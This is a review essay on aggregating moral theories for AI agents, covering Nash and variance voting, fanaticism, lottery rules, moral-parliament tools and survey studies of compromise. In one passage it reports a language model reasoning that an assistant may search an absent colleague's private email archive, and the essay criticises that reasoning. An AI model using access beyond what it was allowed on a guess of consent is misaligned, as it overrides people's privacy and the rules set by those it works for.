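Under Nash voting, the agent almost never threw the switch. It pushed the man if utilitarianism had slightly more credence and did nothing if deontology had slightly more. Ecoffet and Lehman call this flaw "No Compromise". The stronger delegate can win outright, so it has no reason to spend votes on its second choice, and the delegates have no way to make deals. When they trained the delegates without fixing which theory they would face, the agent did sometimes throw the switch. Newberry and Ord's imaginary delegates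 also compromise out of ignorance, in their case about how the votes will be counted, so neither design explains why a well-informed majority would compromise.

Nash voting can also be insensitive to stakes. In the classic trolley problem, where the switch diverts the trolley into one person and there is nobody to push, the agent followed the theory with more credence whether X was 2 or 10. Votes left over at the end are worthless, so both delegates use all their votes on the one decision. When the agent faced two trolley problems with a single budget of votes, without knowing how many people the second would involve, the delegates learned to save votes if the first had low stakes.

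Variance voting was sensitive to stakes in every version, but only because σ is an average over many situations. Dividing by the spread within a single two-action decision would always give votes of +1 and −1, however large X was. Ecoffet and Lehman drew X at random between 1 and 10 during training. In a simplified version with one decision per run, the agent saves ten people if the credence in utilitarianism is above 37%, and five people if it is above 57%. If X had ranged up to 100, saving five people would have required a credence of 93%. The weight given to five lives therefore depends partly on which other problems the designers happened to include.

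A related weakness appears when the agent has a third option, a "doomsday" event that scores −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. The agent never triggers it, but having the option makes the agent more likely to let the trolley run. For X = 5, again taken as the only decision, the credence in utilitarianism needed to throw the switch rises from 50% to about 89%, because the −300 stretches the utilitarian scale until the difference between −1 and −5 is very small by comparison. Abdullah's unfundable rat experiment distorted his grant decision in the same way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's precaution of ignoring any option that some alternative beats on every theory also works here. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the option would return to the calculation if the agent had any credence in even one theory that favours doomsday.

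Nash voting does not have this problem. Arrow's theorem suggests that a trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Variance voting satisfies Pareto efficiency but violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Ecoffet and Lehman guess, without proof, that Nash voting does the reverse.

The experiments use toy environments, and each theory is a row of numbers that the researchers made up. They trained each variant once, and where training didn't settle down, they chose the result that looked most representative to them. Nash voting never settled on a pair of double trolley problems. One can work out most of the flaws on paper, so the experiments mainly add evidence about how hard it is to train competing delegates. They also can't show that the agent behaves morally. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) makes this objection to an earlier toy study by Abel and colleagues,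 arguing that maximising a reward makes a policy moral only if the reward measures something moral. The same objection applies when there are two rewards and a vote.

### The doomsday button

Since Arrow's theorem covers only rules without chance, a lottery might seem to be a way out. The simplest one draws a theory at random at each decision, with a probability equal to its credence, and takes that theory's favourite action. Proportional chances voting amounts to the same thing if the delegates make no deals. Ecoffet and Lehman reject such rules because of a case like this one:

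| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0 | 50 | −1,000 | 39.9% |
| Theory 2 | 100 | 50 | −10,000 | 60% |

A third theory, opposed to all technology, has the remaining 0.1% and favours C, which might shut down the internet forever. In a single draw, the chance of C is one in a thousand. Over *n* draws it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which passes one half after 693 draws and 99% after about 4,600. An agent that drew once a second would probably have chosen C within twelve minutes, and no later draw could undo it. This differs from fanaticism because the third theory can prevail through repeated draws alone, without assigning enormous stakes to the choice.

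The proposed fix is to draw once, before deployment, and use that draw to choose a whole policy instead of a single action. One agent's risk then stays at 0.1% however long it runs. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt this would work in practice. Many teams would deploy agents, each with its own draw, and a thousand independent draws would bring the overall risk back up to 63%. A team would also have to draw again every time it revised its credences.

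The repair also means that if the draw picks one theory's favourite policy, that theory controls everything the agent ever does and the others have no influence. Action B, which scores 50 on both of the main theories, still never happens. A 0.1% chance of an irreversible disaster is far too high when 99.9% of the credence is in theories that oppose it. It seems better to drop the lottery and let the option with the most votes win, as Newberry and Ord do.

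Under variance voting, a theory with 0.1% credence has very little influence. Nash voting is less safe, because that theory's delegate could decide alone once the others had used up their budgets. The other delegates would therefore always have to save some votes. Ecoffet and Lehman also wonder whether delegates might learn to create crises that exhaust their opponents' budgets, but they didn't test this.

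*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that compares whole policies but excludes random ones, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. The people responsible for the system rank the moral theories by priority, with ties allowed, instead of assigning them credences. The planner then uses "hypothetical retrospection", an idea from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, to assess each policy in hindsight from every outcome it could lead to. A theory yields an objection to a policy if another policy could have ended better and also had better prospects at the time of the choice, so a policy isn't faulted for bad luck alone. The planner weights each objection by the probability of the outcome and selects the policy with the lowest total.

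Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on a story about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. If Hal's welfare and Carla's rank equally, the planner sends him to steal it, with a total of 0.109. Adding an absolute ban on stealing, at the same rank, leaves the plan unchanged but raises the total to 0.237. The higher total shows that the plan has become harder to defend, which a bare vote wouldn't record. If Carla's welfare ranks first, Hal has to stay at home and will probably die, because any risk to her rules out the theft. A strict ranking therefore gives the top theory complete control wherever it has a preference. Equal ranking is also insensitive to stakes, because the planner counts objections without measuring how serious they are. The test involved only 286 combinations of situation and time, and Kolker and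 colleagues recommend the method only for small problems, because they expect the computing time to grow exponentially.

### The scores themselves

Ecoffet and Lehman can rescale every theory because they assume that scores on different theories aren't comparable. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, assume that they are, so a score of −10,000 on one theory means something ten thousand times as bad as −1 on another. Rescaling would then hide how much is at stake under each theory, so they look for other ways to control fanaticism.

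In one example, a firefighting robot has time to deal with only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room. The left-hand room has four residents, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home.

| | Utilitarianism (99%) | Deontology (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | **−11.98** |

Under MEC the robot goes right because of a theory with 1% credence. Szabo and colleagues generalise this by saying that a group of theories dominates if the final ranking is the one the group would produce on its own and differs from the one the remaining theories would produce. A rule is *k*-fanatical if, for any starting theories and actions, one can add a group of theories that has a total credence of at most *k* and dominates. They prove that MEC is *k*-fanatical for every *k*, however small. Maximin,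 which ignores credences, is also *k*-fanatical for every *k*.

Szabo and colleagues propose two replacements. The first, the trimmed mean, discards the lowest scores for each action, up to a total credence of *k*, and does the same with the highest. It then averages the rest. With *k* at 10%, the robot ignores deontology and goes left. Trimming only stops theories from dominating if their combined credence is *k* or less, so deontology would have no influence at 10% credence but would dictate the robot's choice at 11%. The second ranks actions by their median score, weighted by credence. It is never fanatical, but any theory with more than half the credence always wins. With 51% credence in utilitarianism, the robot would still go left, however terrible that was according to a theory with 49%. They acknowledge this drawback and favour moderate trimming, but don't say how much is moderate.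 A designer who chooses *k* is deciding how small a moral minority must be before the system may ignore it.

*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) uses a language model to supply the scores. The agent first learns its main task. Given a written description of each situation, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rates the available actions from five moral standpoints: consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice. The combined ratings become the reward in a second round of training, which penalises the agent for moving too far from its original policy.

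They combine the ratings with a technique for merging readings from several sensors, which gives less weight to a source that conflicts with the others. This makes sense for sensors, because the one that disagrees is probably faulty. It is harder to justify for moral views, because the dissenting view may be the only one that accounts for something important.

Both tests are again toy problems. In one, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid to fetch milk, and should comfort crying babies and avoid waking sleeping ones. In the other, a car on a five-lane road should rescue trapped grandmothers without crashing or changing lanes too often. The sensor method mostly did better than a majority vote, a plain average or taking the highest rating, though it did worse on lane changes, and the size of the difference depended on the task. But the researchers judged performance against goals they had written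 themselves, so the experiments still rely on hand-written morality, now in the evaluation instead of the rewards. In the milk task, a simple hand-written reward beat the language model's ratings.

The model also made mistakes that had little to do with ethics. Sometimes it recommended going right to get closer to the milk, even after stating that a sleeping baby was to the right and that waking it would be wrong. Going up would also have led closer to the milk. The larger GPT-4o handled a similar prompt better, so newer models may well avoid this error.

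### Credences that depend on the situation

All the credences so far stay fixed while the agent acts. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should vary, because a theory that requires long calculations deserves less weight when the agent has no time to do them properly. They allow a theory's credence to differ even between two actions in the same situation. When it does, a broad class of aggregation methods, including MEC, violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to place one action above another whenever every theory scores it higher.

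The robot is now in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The left room contains insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade lasts, and the right room contains one unconscious patient. Under act utilitarianism, the robot calculates the consequences of each act. Under two-level utilitarianism, it follows good general rules and calculates only where no rule applies. One of these rules (save lives wherever possible) covers the right room, but none covers the left. Both theories favour the left room, act utilitarianism by 1 to 0 and two-level utilitarianism by 4 to 3.

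The initial credences are 0.6 and 0.4. Since the robot has little computing power, Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence by 0.1 when a score comes from calculation and by 1 when it comes from a rule. They then rescale the credences for each room so they add up to 1.

| | Credence for left room | Score of left room | Credence for right room | Score of right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
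| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | **2.61** |

The robot goes right, against both theories. Szabo and Modgil explain this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when one combines the groups. Their illustration is university admissions, and made-up numbers show how it works:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
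|---|---|---|
| Easy department | 6 of 8 (75%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Hard department | 0 of 2 (0%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Both together | 6 of 10 (60%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Women do better in each department but worse overall because most of them applied to the hard one. In the robot's case, the theories correspond to the departments, the left room to the women and the right room to the men. Two-level utilitarianism is like the easy department because it gives both rooms high scores. It carries 87% of the weight in the right room's average but only 40% in the left room's.

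The general proof requires that the context can shift the credences to any values. It also requires that whenever one theory scores action *a* higher than another theory scores action *b*, some set of credences puts *a* first. MEC meets the second requirement, but it can't violate weak Pareto if each theory has the same credence for every action.

Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation is not a defect and that it exposes the limits of methods that ignore context. The analogy seems to point the other way. In the admissions table, someone who wants to know whether the departments favour men should trust the separate figures, because the combined one misleads. By the same reasoning, the robot should trust the two theories where they agree. The rescaling step is also odd, because it returns the left room's credences to exactly 0.6 and 0.4 even though both of that room's scores rest on unreliable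 calculations.

These credences conflate how plausible a theory is with how well the robot can apply it. A robot that can't predict how long the blockade will last is uncertain about a fact, and it could allow for that in the scores instead. If the blockade may well end soon, the insulin is worth less on both theories. Both might then favour the patient, and the robot could choose the patient without going against either theory.

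## Which compromises people themselves prefer

Philosophers who argue for one way of combining moral views usually rely on their own reactions to invented cases, as Newberry and Ord do with an agent torn between two theories. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, checked such reactions against the judgements of several hundred Americans. They compared the utilitarian sum, which adds up the groups' benefits, with the Nash product, which multiplies them. They knew of only one earlier experiment comparing the two, in which the economist Ken Binmore and colleagues found it harder to steer participants towards the utilitarian answer than towards the Nash answer.

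Moore and colleagues also considered modelling a moral parliament as a game in which groups take turns to vote under proportional chances voting. In such a game, small groups can free-ride on one another. Suppose a group with 40% of the votes wants something that two groups with 30% each dislike. Each small group values its own favourite at 10, a shared compromise at 6 and everything else at 0. If both vote for the compromise, each expects 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, which is better than the 3 each expects if both vote for their favourites. But a group that votes for its favourite while the other backs the compromise expects 3 + 1.8 = 4.8, so each is tempted to let the other compromise alone. Newberry and Ord's delegates avoid this problem only if their deals are binding. Moore and colleagues used the Nash product instead, because it is the standard model of bargaining and always gives an answer without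 any negotiation.

### Three proposals for a health department

Participants imagined that their local health department wanted advice on three proposals. Each proposal would help three equal groups by shortening their wait for an appointment, cutting their travel time, lowering the cost of a visit or adding years to their lives. Participants had to choose the "best compromise". In one scenario, two of the proposals reduced the cost of a visit by these amounts:

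| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal proposal | $1 | $101 | $101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Equal proposal | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | **132,651** |

In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. The two rules disagreed in only 162 of these 19,657 scenarios, and Moore and colleagues drew 18 of the 162 at random. In a second set, the benefits were random whole numbers from 1 to 101.

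Nine numbers are a lot to take in, so some participants also saw charts. In a bar chart, the total area of a proposal's bars corresponded to the sum. In a three-dimensional chart, each proposal was a box whose volume corresponded to the product. Moore and colleagues recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and admitted only people who got all 13 questions right in a chart-reading test. Of 3,239 candidates, 646 passed. Each condition had 102 participants, who gave these answers in the main set:

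| | No chart | Area chart | Volume chart | Both charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules disagree (216 answers)** | | | | |
| Chose the product's option | 116 | 165 | 145 | 158 |
| Chose the sum's option | 37 | 26 | 38 | 24 |
| Chose the remaining option | 63 | 25 | 33 | 34 |
| **Rules agree (132 answers)** | | | | |
| Chose the option both rules favour | 56 | 97 | 85 | 100 |

When participants saw charts, 67% to 76% of their answers followed the product, and the random numbers produced the same trend. The charts don't seem to have pushed people towards the rule they illustrated, because participants followed the product most often with the area chart, which illustrates the sum. However, a bar chart makes it very obvious when one group gets almost nothing.

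The answers given without charts are weaker evidence. When the best option was the same under both rules, participants picked it in only 42% of these answers, compared with the 33% expected from guessing, so many of them probably weren't following the numbers. Even so, they chose the product rule's option about three times as often as the sum rule's.

### Other rules that fit the answers

People can choose the equal proposal without multiplying, and Moore and colleagues doubt that anyone multiplied in their head. Maximin, which ranks proposals only by their worst-off group, also selects the equal proposal. Maximin and the product can never strictly disagree in the main set, because any proposal that gives every group at least 51 has a product of at least 132,651, while any proposal that gives some group 1 has a product of at most 10,201. The two rules can disagree on other numbers. For example,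 (2, 101, 101) has a larger product than (20, 20, 20) but a smaller minimum. Moore and colleagues report a strong preference for the product over maximin, and most of the evidence for it must come from the random set.

Another rival starts from the average benefit and subtracts a penalty for inequality:

(1 − α) × (average benefit) − α × (average gap between two groups)

A higher α means greater aversion to inequality. At α = 0.3, the unequal proposal scores 0.7 × 67.7 − 0.3 × 66.7 = 27.4, and the equal one scores 0.7 × 51 = 35.7. At every α where this rule and the product disagreed, participants preferred the product's option. But at 0.2 and 0.3 the two rules never disagreed in the scenarios tested, so participants' answers fit a moderately inequality-averse sum just as well. Very high values fail because the rule then counts little besides the gaps between groups. At α = 1, it counts only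 the gaps, so giving every group 1 is as good as giving every group 51.

The answers may even be compatible with plain utilitarianism. The scenarios give amounts in dollars, days, minutes and years, but a utilitarian cares about how much these improve people's lives. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, so someone who thinks each extra dollar matters less than the last could choose the equal proposal just by adding up welfare. The equal proposal can still win if returns diminish more slowly than a logarithm. If welfare grows with the square root of the benefit, the equal proposal is worth 21.4 and the unequal one 21.1. This explanation is more plausible for years of life than for minutes of travel. Separate results for the four kinds of benefit could test it, but Moore and colleagues pooled them.

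Moore and colleagues cite other experiments, by Bruner and by Frohlich and colleagues, in which participants preferred the largest sum to the distribution that was best for the least advantaged. These results don't conflict with Moore and colleagues' own. The sum, the product and maximin belong to one mathematical family, ordered by how heavily they penalize inequality, and the product lies between the other two. People may well reject maximin when it takes too much from the others, and reject the sum when it leaves somebody with almost nothing.

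Moore and colleagues present their results as support for contractualism, the view that morality depends on what people would agree to. That is fair, but contractualists don't all favour the Nash product. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) describes how John Rawls derived maximin from an agreement among people who don't know their own place in society. David Gauthier originally proposed keeping the largest relative concession as small as possible. In the example, the group that concedes most gives up about half of what it could have had if the equal proposal is chosen, and nearly everything if the unequal one is. Gauthier's rule therefore recommends the equal proposal, as do the Nash product and maximin.

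### From health benefits to moral views

These results leave several gaps for a designer who wants to apply them to moral disagreement. The benefits in the experiment never exceeded 101, so it didn't test fanaticism, one of the main objections to the sum, in which a group claims that its stakes are, say, a million times greater than anyone else's. All the proposals also made everyone at least slightly better off, so the unequal one resembles an extreme action only loosely. A group that gets $1 off its medical bills has been neglected, but nobody has done anything to it that it finds intolerable. People who object to an AI system's behaviour on moral grounds often complain that it has done something they find intolerable.

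The groups were also the same size, although the hardest cases involve small minorities. The Nash product raises each group's benefit to the power of its share of the population. If Group 1 makes up a share *s* and the other two split the rest, the unequal proposal scores 101^(1−*s*) and the equal one still scores 51. The unequal proposal wins once *s* falls below about 15%. So the Nash product too can favour a proposal that sacrifices a small group's interests, at least on this scale, and the experiment didn't test whether people would agree with that result.

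The sum, which participants rejected, can be better for everyone when the choice is repeated. Suppose an AI system faces this choice three times, and a different group gets the $1 each time. Choosing by the sum gives each group $203 in total, while choosing by the product gives each group $153. If the same group gets the $1 every time, the objection to the sum still applies in full. Applying the product to the whole series would handle both cases, but someone must decide which choices belong to one series, as in Jenny's problem.

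The wording may also have influenced the answers. People might think that the equal proposal is the best *compromise* but that the department should choose the other one because it does more good. The participants were all adults in the United States, experienced at online tasks and good at reading charts, so Moore and colleagues call for research on cultural differences.

Even a clear popular preference wouldn't prove that a rule is right. Choosing the rule that most people like applies majority rule to the choice of rules, and Baum points out that any process for settling such questions needs voters and a rule of its own. But philosophers who defend particular rules also appeal to intuition, and the intuitions of several hundred people with no theory to defend are a useful check on those of a few specialists. The findings also matter because developers need to be able to justify an AI system's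 decisions to the people who have to live with them, and leaving one group with almost nothing is harder to justify when most people see that as a bad compromise.

In existing data, the sum and the product rarely disagree. Moore and colleagues converted three existing data sets into groups with numerical benefits and counted the disagreements:

| Data set | What it contains | Cases where the rules disagree |
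|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | Values for and against everyday acts, with their relevance | 1.5% (1,521 of 98,694) |
| NLPositionality | Ratings of behaviour by people from different demographic groups | 1% (3 of 291) |
| Moral Machine | Preferences in different countries about whom a self-driving car should spare | 0.7% (89 of 12,600) |

Moore and colleagues print 15% for Value Kaleidoscope, but their counts give 1.5%. They describe all these figures as ballparks. In the scenarios they generated, the rate rose from 0.8% to 17% when they replaced the three fixed values with random numbers from 1 to 101. If the choice of rule rarely mattered in somebody else's data, a designer still can't assume it is unimportant. Even a small percentage can be many decisions if a system makes millions of them.

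### Simulating an agreement

Moore and colleagues also gave the scenarios to language models, with written calculations in place of the charts. Where the rules disagreed, OpenAI's GPT-4 picked the product's option in 60 to 67 of 72 answers, depending on the condition, and never picked the sum's. Where the rules agreed, it picked the shared option in only 16 to 26 of 40 answers. It could usually identify the largest area or volume when asked to, so Moore and colleagues concluded that it failed to recognise when to use the calculation, which they saw as an important difference from people. However, where the rules agreed, GPT-4 scored 40% without the written calculations and people scored 42% without charts, so most of the difference comes from how much the aids helped. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus behaved much like GPT-4. Both models are now several generations old, so these results are mainly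 of historical interest.

Sydney Levine, who worked on that experiment, has since proposed a way for AI systems to use agreements without holding a negotiation each time. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, argue that a system should aim at what the affected people would agree to under ideal conditions, but use cheaper methods when working that out would cost too much. It could follow an existing rule, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or simulate a negotiation. For the most important and novel cases, real people could negotiate. The system would choose the method *m* that maximises

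E[ Πᵢ Δuᵢ(x_m) − C(*m*, x_m) ]

Here x_m is the arrangement that the method recommends, Δuᵢ is person *i*'s gain compared with no cooperation, and C is the cost of using the method. Subtracting C makes the choice depend on the units used to measure each person's gain, whereas a choice based on the Nash product alone does not. If two people gain 2 and 3, the product is 6, so a method that costs 10 isn't worth using. If the first person's gain is measured in units a tenth the size, it becomes 20, the product becomes 60, and the same method is worth using. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to state the idea, and they don't calculate it in their experiment.

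That experiment used DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Each model judged 240 cases in which an AI agent could break a rule. In the 120 easy cases, breaking the rule would do serious harm for a small benefit to one party. In the 120 hard cases, breaking it would do little harm and benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Levine and colleagues counted breaking the rule as correct in every hard case.

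When prompted to apply rules, the models wrote little and did well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. When prompted to simulate a negotiation, they were almost always correct but wrote the most. When prompted to choose between these methods according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake, they remained accurate and wrote less than in the negotiations but more than when applying rules. Models that simply answered yes or no also did fairly well, though less so on the hard cases.

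The researchers wrote the "correct" answers themselves, based on mutual benefit, and in the negotiation prompt they told the models to look for mutual benefit. The high accuracy mostly shows that the models could follow this instruction, not that people would approve of the answers, some of which are questionable. In one hard case, an AI assistant can save a project by searching the private email archive of Chloe, a colleague who is away and unreachable. DeepSeek R1 refused both when told to apply rules and when asked for a bare answer. When told to simulate a negotiation, it concluded that Chloe would agree, since the project would bring her a bonus and job security. The researchers had also told it to assume that the decision wouldn't necessarily set a precedent. That assumption is wrong for a widely used AI system, because many copies will reason in the same way. Rules about access exist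 partly so that people don't have to trust an assistant's guess about what they would have agreed to.

There is better evidence that people reason about hypothetical agreements. In a dilemma that Levine has used in several studies, a rich stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property while the neighbour is away. Replacing one flower with a plastic one for $1 million seems easier to excuse than pouring concrete down the drains for ten cents. In research that Le Pargneux reviews, a model based on what the two neighbours would agree to explained judgements that models based only on rules or only on total benefit did not. This supports the proposal as a description of how people reason. But someone guessing what a neighbour would agree to usually knows the neighbour and has to face them afterwards, so they have reasons to be cautious that an AI system may lack.

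### Deferring to better reflection

People might also accept a procedure for settling moral disputes without agreeing on what it should decide. Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022), in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, surveyed about a thousand Americans to find out. The respondents disagreed sharply on eight moral questions. For example, about 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their moral beliefs in the next ten years.

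Respondents then said how far they agreed that a good social policy is one that results from each of seven methods:

- a representative body, such as an elected government
- a team of world-class experts
- maximising happiness
- choosing what most people consent to
- choosing what the respondent's friends and family agree with
- thinking about the issue for a very long time
- a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree

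They answered for society in general, and then for an imaginary future society. Its members are much cleverer and better educated than people today, have all they need, consider every perspective and want the best solution. Finally, they supposed that this society had reached the opposite view to their own, first in general and then on abortion.

Average support rose for the ideal society and fell when the conclusions went against the respondent's views, most of all on abortion. Even then, it stayed above neutral for every method except friends and family. Democracy was the most popular choice overall.

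This is encouraging, but there are good reasons to discount it. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, as Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge. Most respondents also expected the methods to bring society closer to their own views, and those who expected this more strongly tended to support the methods more. Asking them to imagine losing on abortion only partly corrects for this, because accepting an imaginary defeat is easier than accepting a real one. Support also weakened when the questions specified that the decision-makers held moral or political beliefs opposed to the respondent's, as some participants in any real procedure will.

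Asking people which methods they agree with in the abstract doesn't settle which rule to use. Respondents could endorse all seven methods, even though the methods would often give different answers. Maximising happiness and choosing what most people consent to were about equally popular as favourites. By contrast, Moore and colleagues' participants strongly preferred one distribution once they saw what each group would get. A designer who wants to know which rule people endorse probably learns more by showing them each rule's results than by describing the rules.

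The first survey didn't mention AI, but a later one by the same team did. According to *Aligned with who*, a summary of that work, the team asked 1,000 Americans in 2023 whose values smarter-than-human assistants, government advisers and robots should have. The researchers concluded that the way developers chose AI systems' values at the time would lead to the option respondents liked least. They also thought respondents might be open to AI systems that follow procedures for arriving at better values.

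## The same delegates under different procedures

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors and charities, released a tool in 2024 that shows what different rules would do with the same moral views. The Moral Parliament Tool divides a budget among projects, and it has three parts:

- Worldviews. Each is a set of weights, usually from 0 to 1, on normative dimensions such as whether benefits go to present or future people.
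- Projects. Each has a size and a breakdown of how its benefits fall along the same dimensions.
- Allocation methods. These turn the worldviews' scores for the projects into a decision.

Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, apply it to a local government with a grant to fight COVID-19. They made up six delegates with equal votes. One of them, Rule of Rescue, cares most about people in immediate danger, so it gives saving lives a weight of 1 and improving lives only 0.1. Antivirals for hospitals are 90% about saving lives and 10% about improving them, which comes to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. The tool does the same for the other five dimensions and multiplies the results:

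0.63 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.91 × 1 ≈ 0.31

Participants supply the weights and experts supply the breakdowns, so that people don't have to know how well antivirals work for their values to count, and so that the same delegates can judge quite different projects.

### Six delegates and five projects

These scores come from the weights and breakdowns that Clatterbuck and colleagues published. Each delegate's favourite is in bold, and all five projects are the same size.

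| Delegate | Air filters in schools | Mask mandates | Antivirals | Vaccine research | Vaccine outreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Engineer | 0.151 | 0.015 | 0.007 | **0.346** | 0.016 |
| Rule of Rescue | 0.002 | 0.163 | **0.310** | 0.002 | 0.059 |
| Capabilities | **0.359** | 0.141 | 0.108 | 0.239 | 0.240 |
| Utilitarian | 0.246 | 0.608 | 0.300 | **0.665** | 0.591 |
| Libertarian | 0.064 | 0.016 | 0.045 | 0.039 | **0.206** |
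| Redress past inequalities | 0.061 | 0.082 | 0.080 | 0.049 | **0.097** |
| Total score | 0.88 | 1.03 | 0.85 | **1.34** | 1.21 |
| Borda points | 12 | 11 | 9 | 11 | **17** |

(Before rounding, Rule of Rescue puts air filters just ahead of research.) If every extra dollar for a project does as much good as the last, the methods recommend the following:

| Method | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | None, because no worldview has more delegates than the others |
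| Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) | Everything to vaccine research |
| Maximin | A very even split |
| Approval voting | Only the two vaccine projects |
| Borda count | Everything to vaccine outreach |
| Instant run-off | Everything to vaccine outreach |
| Moral marketplace | A third each to research and outreach, a sixth each to air filters and antivirals |
| Nash bargaining | A spread over several projects |

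Only half of the delegates approve of the split that wins under approval voting, so it is not a consensus. Mask mandates get nothing in the marketplace because no delegate ranks them first, although the Utilitarian ranks them second.

The assumed return on extra money matters almost as much as the method. By default, the tool assumes that a project's value grows with the square root of its funding, so each extra dollar does less good than the last. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* reports that under this assumption MEC gives only a slight majority of the budget to the two vaccine projects. The scores in the table imply about 31% for research, 25% for outreach and 18% for the mask mandates. Maximin now leans towards antivirals. So two designers using the same delegates and the same rule could recommend 100% or 31% for research, depending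 on a non-moral assumption about how a project's value grows with funding.

### Why two of the rules disagree

MEC picks research, whereas the Borda count picks outreach, because under MEC one delegate's strong preference can outweigh several weaker ones. The Social Engineer wants to transform healthcare for future societies. Outreach helps only present people and changes nothing systemic, so two of its multipliers are 0.25 and 0.1, and the Social Engineer scores research higher by 0.330. The Utilitarian also prefers research, by 0.074. The other four prefer outreach, by 0.167 (Libertarian), 0.057 (Rule of Rescue), 0.048 (Redress) and 0.001 (Capabilities). These total 0.273, less than the Social Engineer's margin alone.

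The Borda count uses only the positions in each delegate's ranking. The Social Engineer and the Utilitarian each rank research two places above outreach, which gives research 4 points over outreach. The other four delegates rank outreach higher by three, two, four and one places, which gives outreach 10 points over research. Outreach therefore wins by 6 points, 17 to 11.

Clatterbuck and colleagues attribute the MEC result to the very strong preferences of the delegates who like research. This is true of the Social Engineer, but the Utilitarian likes outreach nearly as much. The result also depends on the scale of each delegate's scores. The Redress delegate scores outreach twice as high as research, but this moves the total by only 0.048, because the delegate gives low weights to many kinds of benefit and so all its scores are small. If each delegate's scores are rescaled so that its worst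 project gets 0 and its best gets 1, MEC picks outreach too, by 3.56 to 2.64. The disagreement therefore comes more from assuming that a score of 0.1 means the same on every worldview than from counting strength of preference.

Maximin goes wrong in a similar way in another of the tool's parliaments, which divides money among farmed chickens, fish, shrimp and insects. Some delegates use generous estimates of how much animals can suffer or flourish, which give shrimp a weight of 0.2. Others rely on measures such as neuron counts, which give shrimp 0.00088. A million dollars reaches about 1.5 billion shrimp or 50 million chickens. Before any adjustment for risk or doubts about sentience, the generous weights give shrimp a score of 300 million and chickens 23 million, while the low weights give shrimp 1.3 million and chickens 1.9 million.

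The Borda count and instant run-off both select shrimp as the single recipient, while maximin gives everything to chickens. Maximin depends only on the lowest score. Delegates who give animals low weights have the lowest scores whichever animal gets the money, so they count as "worst off" and decide the outcome simply because they think animals matter less.

Rethink Priorities also modelled the effective altruism community, whose members try to do the most good. Based on a 2019 survey of the community, about two-thirds of the delegates represented forms of utilitarianism. My Favourite Theory strongly favoured projects against global catastrophes, MEC divided the money between shrimp and AI risk, and instant run-off chose shrimp. Approval voting, the marketplace and bargaining spread the money widely. The effect of changing a factual assumption also depends on the rule. When all worldviews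 were equally represented, making one project against existential threats ten times larger won it support under MEC and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting.

### People who put life above everything

The charity evaluator GiveWell commissioned a survey of people similar to those its charities help, to learn how much they value saving a life compared with extra income. Some respondents valued a life at figures like $10 million, and others chose saving lives over any amount of money. Rethink Priorities points out that these respondents have very little influence if GiveWell takes the median answer, but could have much more under minimax (which the tool calls maximin), MEC or approval voting. It also notes reasons to doubt that their answers express stable preferences.

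The observation about the median is right, but the others depend on details. Suppose seven people think a life is worth 50 years of doubled income and three think it is worth 10,000. One project saves a life, and another provides 100 years of doubled income. The median is 50, so the income project wins. If every score is in years of income, MEC favours saving the life by 30,350 to 1,000. But the tool usually gives each worldview's most important outcome a score of 1. Everyone then scores the life at 1, while the seven score the income project at 2 and the three score it at 0.01, so MEC favours income by about 14 to 10. The three people hold the same views in both calculations, but in the second those views lower their score for income instead of raising their score for the life, so they can't dominate the total.

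Maximin does give them control in the tool's units, because 0.01 is the lowest score anyone gives either project. Approval voting gives them three votes out of ten, which matters only if the other seven are divided or easy to please. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to the tool's rules, describes approval voting as resistant to fanaticism, because fanatics approve of little besides their favourite and so have less say over everything else. The choice of units can therefore determine whether a rule protects a committed minority or silences it, and few participants would think to ask about that choice.

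### From budgets to an AI's choices

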